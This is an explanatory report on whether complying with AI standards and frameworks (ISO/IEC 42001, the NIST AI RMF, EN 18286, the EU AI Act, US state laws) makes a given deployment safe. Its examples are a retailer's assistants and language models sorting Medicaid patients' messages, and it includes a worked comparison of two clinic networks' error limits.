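# Whether complying with AI standards is enough for safe deployment, or safeguards must be tailored to each use

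## The question and the terms it needs

An AI standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes requirements or guidance for building, managing or using AI systems. Companies, hospitals and public agencies that deploy AI can follow these standards, and for some they can pay an outside auditor to certify that they comply. They can also adopt trustworthiness frameworks, which list the properties and practices expected of a good system. Opinions differ on whether these measures are enough to make a particular use of AI safe, or whether each use also needs safeguards designed for its own users, tasks and hazards.

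The difficulty is easiest to see when one company's language models are used in two places. Lowe's, an American chain of home-improvement shops, runs two assistants on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), Mylow advises customers on the website, and Mylow Companion advises roughly 300,000 staff across 1,700 stores. A typical question is which paint finish is easy to clean, where a bad answer wastes a tin of paint. Mistakes on other questions can have more serious consequences. Seemantini Godbole, the Lowe's executive in charge of AI, contrasts a kitchen renovation with a T-shirt that a customer can return.

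Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a different job, finding hazards in patients' text messages. They collected 2,000 messages sent to a care network by patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians reviewed every message and found a hazard, such as a child's overdose or an obstetric problem, in 165 of them. GPT-5.5, instructed to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt, caught 53 of the 165 and raised 252 false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49. Later models may do better, but nobody could have predicted these figures from the models' performance in a paint aisle.

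An earlier hospital experiment looks far more encouraging. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025) further trained OpenAI's older GPT-4o on messages from one Illinois health system and reported 97.5% accuracy in telling urgent messages from the rest. They had only 280 labelled messages for training and testing combined, and caution that nobody has verified the result elsewhere. Accuracy can also mislead when most messages are harmless. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 91% of Basu and colleagues' messages correctly but missed 162 of the 165 hazards.

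OpenAI does not name the model version behind the Lowe's assistants, but a retailer could use GPT-5.5 for the same work. Any certificate OpenAI held for its own processes would then be the same whether the model was used in a shop or a clinic.

### Standards, audits and certificates

*Standard*, from Croatia's national standards body (HZN), gives the usual definition of a standard as a document that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves, and that offers rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Drafters therefore write for many users, most of whom they will never meet. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish many of the international standards, including those on AI.

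Some standards contain requirements, while others contain only recommendations. An auditor can certify an organisation only against requirements, as ISO explains in *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, contains requirements, so an organisation can be certified against it. The standard is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so either a hospital using a model or the company that trained it could seek certification.

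ISO's *Competency or management system based standards* (2021) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of gathering evidence on how far an organisation fulfils such requirements. An organisation can audit itself and declare its own conformity, or a customer or regulator can audit it. In certification, an independent outside body gives written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not issue certificates itself, according to its *Conformity assessment*. A company's statement that it "follows" a standard may therefore rest on an outside audit or only on the company's own word.

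What a certificate covers depends on the type of standard. A product standard can specify how hard a blow a helmet must absorb, and a laboratory can test this by striking one and measuring the result. A management system standard deals with how an organisation sets its policies and objectives and runs the processes meant to achieve them. A certificate of this type covers only the management system, not the organisation as a whole or its products.

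ISO 9001 is the general standard for quality management. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, published by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose members check the competence of certifiers, says a certified organisation is expected to deliver products that consistently meet customers' requirements and the law. But those requirements come from outside the standard, so a firm could consistently meet a weak specification and still sell a weak product.

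Food safety is a closer parallel for AI, because companies certified to ISO 22000 must analyse their own hazards and validate the measures that control them. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* promises assurance that the food is safe. But it also states that even this certification does not mean that the company will never have to recall a product, that its products are certified, or that the certifier has verified full compliance with the law.

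ISO 22000 also makes it hard to treat standards and tailoring as alternatives. Under ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, drafters should decide who will assess the risk. A committee can assess specific, known hazards itself and write the result into a product standard, or it can leave the assessment to the manufacturer or supplier, as in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Complying with a standard like ISO 14971 therefore already involves some tailoring. The weak point is then the quality of the assessment, because an auditor can more easily establish that a company looked for hazards than that it found the ones that mattered.

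### Trustworthiness frameworks

The American standards agency NIST offers a widely used trustworthiness framework. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), one chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability: it does its intended job and goes on doing it
- safety: under defined conditions, it does not endanger people, property or the environment
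- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps
- accountability and transparency: people can find out how it was built and who answers for it
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy: it limits intrusion and protects personal data
- fairness: the people responsible for it keep harmful bias in check

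NIST, which is now revising the framework, leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) takes an engineering perspective and similarly argues that improving each property separately and then combining the results does not guarantee a more trustworthy system. An organisation could address every characteristic on the list and still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy in its own clinic or shop.

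These lists grew out of the ethics principles of the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies, and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, 87% of the documents mentioned transparency and 71% mentioned avoidance of harm. The documents agreed less than those numbers suggest, because they differed on what the principles meant and how to carry them out.

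In 2018 the European Commission asked an expert group for AI ethics guidelines. The group's draft drew more than 500 comments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, and the final version of April 2019 called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust and that meets seven key requirements. It included a checklist for developers and deployers. In *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025) date the Commission's proposal for an AI Act to April 2021, NIST's framework to January 2023 and the EU's approval of the Act to 2024. ISO and IEC issued the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) in December 2023. Within about five years, a certifiable standard and a law had been added to the voluntary principles, although Gadekallu and colleagues still find no agreed definition of trustworthy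 AI.

### What "safe" means for one deployment

Safety engineers can call something "safe" even though it carries some risk. In their guide for drafters, ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Residual risk is what remains after all protective measures are in place. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", and safety is freedom from risk above that level. They advise against using "safety" as a label, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word as a guarantee.

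Under this definition, a deployment is safe if its residual risk is acceptable in a stated use. That use has to include what ISO and IEC call reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning behaviour that the supplier did not intend but could readily predict. Their definition of harm covers damage to people's health, property and the environment. Frameworks for AI also include unfair treatment and loss of privacy.

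Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, requires intolerable risk to be defined case by case for electrical storage systems. NIST, too, wants the decision to deploy an AI system to be based on an assessment of its context. A deployment context consists of the users, their language, the task, the data, the surrounding workflow, the connected tools and the consequences of error. The table compares the two uses of language models on each point. It draws on accounts by OpenAI and by Basu and colleagues and, for the shop assistant's technical design, on a description by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

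| Part of the context | Home-improvement advice | Sorting patients' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Shoppers and shop staff | Medicaid patients, or parents writing for a child |
| Task | Recommend products and explain projects | Flag hazards and recommend how urgently to act |
| Language | Everyday questions; staff ask nearly half of theirs aloud | Short texts at a fourth- to fifth-grade reading level, often colloquial |
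| Data | The retailer's own product and project information | Symptoms and other health details |
| Workflow | Staff weigh the advice before passing it on; online customers get it directly | The tool screens each message on arrival |
| Connected tools | Live look-up of stock and location | In some set-ups, a store of earlier messages with physicians' labels |
| Consequences of error | Wasted money, or injury if the job involves wiring | A delayed response to an emergency |

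Several of these differences directly affect risk. ISO and IEC break the probability of harm down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A shop assistant's mistake often reaches a member of staff who can recognise it. If a tool marks an urgent message as routine and no clinician looks again, the chance of catching the mistake largely disappears. Language also matters. Basu and colleagues compared the real messages with 41 physician-scripted scenarios and found colloquial expressions in 59.1% of the real messages and 19.5% of the scripted ones. Hazards made up 8% of the real messages and 66% of the scripted ones, so a tool that does well on the scripted set has been tested on a different population of messages.

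The same study quantifies residual risk. For sorting messages without a physician, the researchers' threshold was catching at least 80% of hazards and correctly clearing at least 80% of harmless messages. No tool or combination of tools met it. One arrangement, in which a clinician would read any message flagged by at least two of thirteen tools, met their separate target for sorting with clinicians' help. It missed 5 hazards per 1,000 messages, and clinicians would have had to read 878 of every 1,000. Whether five misses are tolerable depends on what would otherwise happen to those patients and whether the clinic has enough staff to read the messages.

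### Tailoring and customisation

Almost every organisation that deploys a language model adapts it somehow, and much of that work has nothing to do with safety. ISO and IEC define a protective measure as one that eliminates a hazard or reduces a risk. In this report, tailoring means designing or adjusting such a measure for one deployment context, while customisation means adaptation that only changes what the product does.

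According to NVIDIA, Lowe's did both kinds of work. It made its assistant more useful to shoppers by training OpenAI's models further on company data and connecting them to live stock information. It also added a protective measure, NeMo Guardrails, which is NVIDIA's software for keeping a model's answers within set limits. This counts as a tailored safeguard only to the extent that Lowe's set those limits for its own hazards. A general safeguard is one that a developer builds once for all uses, such as training a model to refuse to help with dangerous requests.

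The intention behind a change does not determine its type. Basu and colleagues tried to give the models local knowledge by showing them, with each new message, eight similar ones that physicians had already labelled. This is a common way to adapt a model to its setting, and the researchers also included it in a package of guardrails drawn from health-care guidance. With the examples, GPT-5.5 caught 43 hazards instead of 53, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36 instead of 49. The change made both systems less safe as measured by missed emergencies, though staff might have welcomed it because false alarms also fell.

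A measure that reduces its target risk can create another, so ISO and IEC tell drafters to check for new hazards. In the same study, a simple statistical classifier with its threshold set to catch nearly everything found 160 of the 165 hazards, but it also flagged 1,665 of the 1,835 harmless messages. In a clinic with few staff, that many alerts could delay the response to real emergencies.

### Three claims about compliance

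People who say that an organisation "complies" may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

**Compliance satisfies the law.** To test this, a lawyer reads the statute, checks whether the authorities recognise the standard and for which duties, and looks at how regulators and courts have treated organisations that followed it. Accident figures are mostly irrelevant. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, following certain standards creates a legal presumption that a system meets the requirements they cover, even without proof that the standards have prevented injuries.

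**Compliance lowers the rate of harm.** This is a statistical claim about many organisations. Testing it requires comparing how often harm occurs in organisations that comply and in similar ones that do not, or before and after adoption. A fair comparison is difficult because careful organisations may be the ones that seek certificates, and they would have had fewer accidents anyway. Better record-keeping can also raise the number of reported incidents while actual harm falls.

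**Compliance makes a given deployment safe.** Evidence for this claim has to come from the deployment itself or one that closely resembles it: tests on messages from its users, a search for its specific hazards, monitoring after launch, and a decision about how much residual risk is acceptable. Engineers sometimes assemble this material into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

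A standard can make deployments much safer on average and still leave a particular one unsafe. Suppose that certification halved the hazards GPT-5.5 missed among the Medicaid messages, from 56 to 28 per 1,000. The model would then catch about two thirds of the hazards, still short of the 80% that Basu and colleagues required before a tool could sort messages without a physician. Conversely, a shop's paint adviser might be acceptably safe even if the shop does not follow ISO/IEC 42001.

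## What the main standards require and what they leave open

ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, and EN 18286, published in 2026, is a European standard for providers that must comply with the EU's AI Act. All three direct organisations to study the setting where a system will be used, but none gives a maximum error rate.

### ISO/IEC 42001

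The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10 and an annex of 38 controls, as Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. A control is a measure for dealing with a risk, such as keeping logs of what a system does. The clauses follow the same cycle as ISO 9001: plan, do, check the results and correct what went wrong.

Clause 4, on context, requires an organisation to identify the internal and external issues that affect its management of AI, find out what interested parties need and decide what the management system will cover, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. The organisation must also consider the purpose of its AI systems and its own role. If a network of clinics buys a tool that sorts patients' messages, the network's interested parties would include patients, clinicians and the health regulator. Because the network sets the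 scope, its certificate might cover the message tool but not the software that books appointments.

Clause 6 contains most of the work on risk. The network would have to:

1. set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones
2. identify risks, estimate their likelihood and their consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and compare them with the criteria
3. choose controls, and check them against the annex in case it has overlooked a necessary one
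4. write a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each control in the annex
5. have designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk

The standard requires the organisation to determine risks according to the system's intended use and the field in which it will operate, so a network that copied its risk assessment from a retailer would not comply. But the network writes the criteria itself in the first step, and its own managers accept the remaining risk in the last step.

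A separate impact assessment covers how the system could affect people outside the organisation. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the technical and social setting. For the clinics, that would mean asking what happens to a patient who describes chest pain in slang, or who assumes that someone reads every message immediately. Another annex suggests where to look for risks. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows that the annex's headings include the complexity of the environment and the level of automation.

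The remaining clauses cover what happens once the system is running. The organisation repeats its assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes. It decides what to monitor and how, audits itself, reports to senior management and corrects failures. Before an outside audit, it should have a stated scope, an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, a statement of applicability, monitoring records and minutes showing that managers reviewed them.

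### How a certification audit works

The certification body, the company that employs the auditors, follows general rules in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. An initial audit has two stages. In the first, auditors read the main documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they interview staff, watch processes and examine a sample of records to check whether people work as the documents describe.

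At the clinic network, an auditor might pick the message tool from the list of AI systems and ask to see its risk assessment. If the assessment lists missed emergencies as a risk, the auditor can look for the matching controls, ask a nurse how they work and check that a manager accepted the residual risk. Monitoring reports should then show whether the tool has stayed within the network's limits. The auditor does not have to test the tool on new messages.

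When the organisation fails to meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the organisation must correct it before receiving a certificate. For a minor one, the certification body can accept a correction plan. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. According to Dhiman, the certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

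DQS, a certification body, presents the certificate as a standardised way for organisations to show that they manage AI responsibly from design to decommissioning. Like other management system certificates, it does not cover the products themselves, as Speeki, a compliance company, warns.

An audit can still find weaknesses. If the network bought the tool without assessing its risks, or noticed a run of missed emergencies and did nothing, auditors should be able to tell from the records or their absence. But the audit sample has to include that system, and a large organisation may have hundreds.

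### The NIST framework and its profiles

Nobody has to follow the NIST framework, and NIST does not certify organisations against it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes it as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", meaning that it is for organisations in every field and does not assume any particular application. It sorts the work into four functions, which Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, summarise in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*:

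- **Govern** covers how the organisation as a whole handles risk.
- **Map** establishes the context in which people will judge a system's risks.
- **Measure** analyses and monitors those risks, using what Map has found.
- **Manage** sets priorities among them and assigns people and money.

Govern applies throughout the organisation, while NIST intends the other three functions for particular systems. Map deals most with context. Under it, the clinic network would write down the tool's purpose, expected users and setting, the laws that apply and how much risk the network will tolerate. Under Measure, it would choose metrics, record its test sets and show how the tool performs in conditions like those in its clinics. Under Manage, it would decide whether to go ahead with the tool and would document the risk that remains.

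These steps come close to instructions for tailoring safeguards to each use. A network that followed them carefully would test the tool on its own patients' messages as well as scripted ones. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It leaves that to the organisation and to the laws and norms of its field.

The evidence can be a risk register, a running record of the risks people have identified and what they decided to do about them. Levene and colleagues treat the register as the main product of this stage. A customer could ask to see it or hire someone to review it.

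NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to one technology or field. The generative AI profile of July 2024 covers systems that produce text, images and other content. According to Dhiman, it identifies twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions, sorted under the four functions. One risk is confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a system presents with confidence. The clinic network might use the profile to decide to test for invented medical advice, but the profile does not set a limit on how often a system can invent advice and still pass.

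On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to version 1.0, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of AI, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The new name therefore does not limit the framework to systems more capable than people. In July 2025, the White House had instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

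NIST does not yet have a profile for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing records or sending messages with little supervision. In June 2026, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page listed the generative AI profile and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Dhiman mentions proposals for an agent profile, but these come from outside NIST.

NIST is working on agents in other ways. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for them, with research topics that include security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In May, NIST staff listed a set of security controls for agents among their proposed publications. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers how organisations should manage agents' identities, and is part of a series that also covers agents' permissions. Such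 work could help a clinic stop an agent from opening the wrong patient's file. It would help less in deciding which appointments the agent can safely move, because an agent with the correct permissions can still postpone an urgent one.

### EN 18286

EN 18286 is the first published European standard written to support the AI Act, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement by CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for it. It sets out a quality management system for AI providers, mainly those with high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in hiring or critical infrastructure. The standard applies across sectors, so makers of recruitment software and makers of medical software can both use it.

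A hospital that buys such a system is normally a deployer, and the standard does not mainly address deployers. A hospital that develops one for its own use takes on the provider's role. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 gives an in-house system as an example of putting AI into service, alongside systems that a company sells.

Unlike ISO 9001, the draft equates quality with meeting every AI Act requirement that applies to providers. A provider first identifies those requirements and writes a strategy for meeting them. The final standard then covers design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, according to *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), a description by BSI, Britain's national standards body.

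EN 18286 deals more directly with the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can decide much of what its management system should achieve, and Dhiman notes that the definition of an unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law. For providers using EN 18286, the law provides part of that definition. BSI says that companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system to the EU AI Act's obligations rather than start again.

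The European standard takes account of context partly through the Act, which ties a provider's duties to the system's intended purpose. The Act also requires training and testing data to reflect the place and circumstances in which people will use the system, as far as that purpose demands. According to BSI, the standard also covers consulting people about fundamental rights and estimating the risk and impact for those the system affects. The draft puts both subjects in an informative annex, which contains guidance but no requirements.

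The Act lets providers of many types of high-risk AI verify their own quality management systems, while other types need an assessment by an outside body. In either case, the evidence should include the compliance strategy, test records, a plan for monitoring the AI system after sale and reports of serious incidents. EN 18286 is one of several standards planned for the Act, and CEN-CENELEC says others will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Following EN 18286 would give a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, and only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

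### The decisions left to the organisation

All three texts require or recommend that someone decide how accurate a system must be, how to test it and how much risk may remain. The table shows who makes each decision. It includes the AI Act's own requirements because EN 18286 is one way to meet them.

| Decision | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EN 18286 and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable error rate | The organisation specifies its own criteria for validating the system | The organisation chooses metrics and performance criteria | The provider sets metrics and thresholds before testing, to suit the intended purpose |
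| Test set | The organisation documents its validation methods and its requirements for data quality | The organisation records its test sets and tests in conditions similar to deployment | The provider uses relevant and sufficiently representative data |
| Residual risk | Designated managers accept it | The organisation sets its own tolerance and decides whether to proceed | The provider judges whether it is acceptable |

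The Act is the most demanding on error rates because a provider has to commit to a threshold before it sees the test results. The provider can't loosen the threshold afterwards to fit a disappointing system. It can still choose a lenient threshold at the start, although it would have to defend that choice as appropriate if an authority asked. A law covering every sector could hardly set one figure for both a recruitment tool and a message sorter, but sector standards can supply some of the missing figures.

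In July 2026 NIST introduced an evaluation platform with its own data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If two vendors' models were tested on the same data, a clinic could compare their scores. It would still have to find out how the model it chose handles messages from its own patients, and what its staff do with the results.

### Two error limits, one certificate

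Suppose two clinic networks, North and South, buy the same message-sorting tool. Each receives 10,000 messages a month, of which 800 describe a hazard, about the share Basu and colleagues found among Medicaid patients. The tool scores every message, and each network chooses the score above which a clinician reads the message immediately. The figures are invented, but the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms is real.

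North lets the tool miss at most 5% of hazards, so it needs a low cut-off, at which the tool also flags half of the harmless messages. South has fewer clinicians and accepts a miss rate of up to 30%, so it can use a higher cut-off, which flags only a tenth of the harmless messages.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on missed hazards | 5% | 30% |
| Hazards missed each month | 40 | 240 |
| Hazards flagged | 760 | 560 |
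| Harmless messages flagged | 4,600 | 920 |
| Messages to read immediately | 5,360 | 1,480 |

Both networks apply for certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Each has described its context, consulted clinicians, assessed the risk of missed emergencies and tested the tool. South explains in its documents that its staff could not keep up with 5,360 urgent messages a month, and a medical director has signed to accept the residual risk. The auditors find that both networks do what their documents describe, and both receive a certificate.

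South's auditor might well think 30% is too high, but can record a nonconformity only by pointing to a requirement that South has failed to meet. The standard sets no figure of its own. The auditor could record a nonconformity if, for example, South's limit broke a law that the network had undertaken to follow, if it contradicted the network's own policy that no emergency should go unread, or if nobody had considered what a missed message could do to a patient.

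A year later, North's miss rate has risen to 6% and South's has fallen to 29%. North now misses 48 hazards a month and South 232. If neither network has acted on its miss rate, North risks a nonconformity because it has exceeded its own limit, while South is still within its limit. An organisation that sets itself a strict target can therefore do worse in an audit than one with a lax target, even though its tool misses far fewer emergencies.

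The miss rates depend on how the networks measure them. To find missed hazards, a clinician has to read a sample of the messages that the tool did not flag. If South counted only patient complaints, it would probably find far fewer than 232. ISO/IEC 42001 requires each network to decide what to monitor and which methods will give valid results, so an auditor could question a count based on complaints. Whether the auditor would do so depends on how well they understand this kind of tool.

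South's patients are not necessarily in more danger, either. Suppose its nurses read every unflagged message by the next morning, while North's staff never read theirs. South's 240 missed hazards then mean delays of up to a day, whereas North's 40 may go unnoticed until the patient writes again or arrives at an emergency department. Comparing the two requires knowing how many of the 240 patients could safely wait overnight, and whether North's clinicians can get through 5,360 urgent messages without delays of their own.

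The certificates confirm that each network tailored its safeguards, but a patient or regulator cannot tell from them which network did it well.

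## What compliance achieves in law

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give neither clinic network special standing under the EU's AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet that requirement. It explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that the standard was unsuitable because it and the Act use different concepts of risk and their management systems have different aims. A standard has to pass through a European procedure to carry legal weight under the Act.

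### From a request to a presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. For AI, the procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular articles of the Act. It made its first request in 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025.
2. Experts on the two bodies' joint AI committee, JTC 21, draft the texts. Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law, but they neither vote nor draft. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry.
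3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard fits the Act and the request.
4. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a provider following the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The Commission's reviewers use a checklist to assess, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied it to all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

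Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can meet the Act in its own way, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its methods are good enough. If it follows a cited standard, an authority that thinks it doesn't comply has to show why.

Authorities can act against an AI system even if it follows a cited standard. Suppose a company builds recruitment software to a cited standard on accuracy, and a national authority finds that the software rejects qualified applicants who have taken career breaks. The authority can investigate and order the company to correct or withdraw the software. If the fault lies in the standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

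Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets an authority demand action over a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Europe's legislators therefore did not treat legal compliance as proof that a system is safe.

### The position in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards in the first request, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026).

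The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the member states instead set new dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July. It moved the duties for systems such as recruitment and credit-scoring software from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

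In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time. People affected by these systems, such as job applicants, might instead object that they must wait sixteen more months for the Act's protection.

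EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the procedure. Its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology law. BSI was already advertising a presumption of conformity in July, after CEN and CENELEC had adopted the standard but before the Commission had cited it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) gives the date as 19 October, which is when the Commission announced the citation.

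EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management. It does not create a presumption that a system is accurate enough, that its data are suitable or that people can oversee it properly. Those requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, and the standards for them are still in development. If a company sold a message sorter in Europe, following EN 18286 could help it defend its procedures for setting and testing a limit on missed emergencies, but it would still have to defend the limit itself.

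There is legal doubt even about whether the presumption covers Article 17. In its 2025 request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but EN 18286 addresses Article 17. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can support Article 17, because it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose and has now cited EN 18286. A court might still have to decide how much protection the citation gives. The question is not urgent, since the Article 17 duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

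### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the ones behind the paint adviser and the message sorter, have separate duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for these companies, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company can use the code to show that it complies, but under the Act only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The code did not come from a European standards body, and the Commission has not cited it as a standard.

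The Commission could adopt the code through an implementing act, which would give the code "general validity" across the EU but would not make it a harmonised standard. A complainant asked for such an act, and in February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that covers the Commission's reasoning, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

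Compliance with the code would give a clinic little assurance that a model is safe for its patients. The code covers documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, severe risks such as help with making biological weapons. A company can follow all of it without testing whether its model recognises a heart attack in a patient's text message.

### What deployers must do themselves

A hospital that buys a compliant high-risk system has its own duties. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent and trained people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

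Article 27 of the Act makes some tailoring compulsory. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe how they will use the system, who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The provider cannot do this for them, because much of the assessment depends on details such as a hospital's patients and staffing.

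A deployer can also become a provider without building anything. Suppose a hospital in Lisbon licenses an office assistant sold for drafting letters and summarising meetings, then uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital has made the system high-risk, and Article 25 makes the hospital its provider.

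The hospital now needs its own risk management, technical documentation, accuracy testing and quality management system, and EN 18286 becomes relevant to it. The assistant's maker must give the hospital information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

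### American state laws

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. It gives a company a defence, known as a safe harbour, if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework and also discovers its own violation through an internal review, so compliance alone is not enough.

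The defence would give little protection to a clinic whose tool missed an emergency. Most of the bans depend on intent, so an honest mistake would probably not break this law. The patient could still sue for negligence, and the defence does not cover negligence claims.

The Texas law also refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile. When federal officials revise the profile, they change what a Texas company has to follow without a vote by the Texas legislature.

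Colorado went further with a 2024 act that would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It would have given a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and giving people a way to have a human review them. It doesn't require a risk management programme, so ISO/IEC 42001 lost its most explicit recognition in American state law before any company could rely on the defence in court.

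California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how it incorporates national and international standards, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

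California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework. As with the two clinic networks, this gives an advantage to whoever sets lax limits, but publication lets outsiders see and criticise those limits, which a certificate alone would not allow.

These laws also target much larger harms than those that arise in a clinic. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model developer could comply fully with these laws while a hospital used its model badly.

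### Who decides questions of rights

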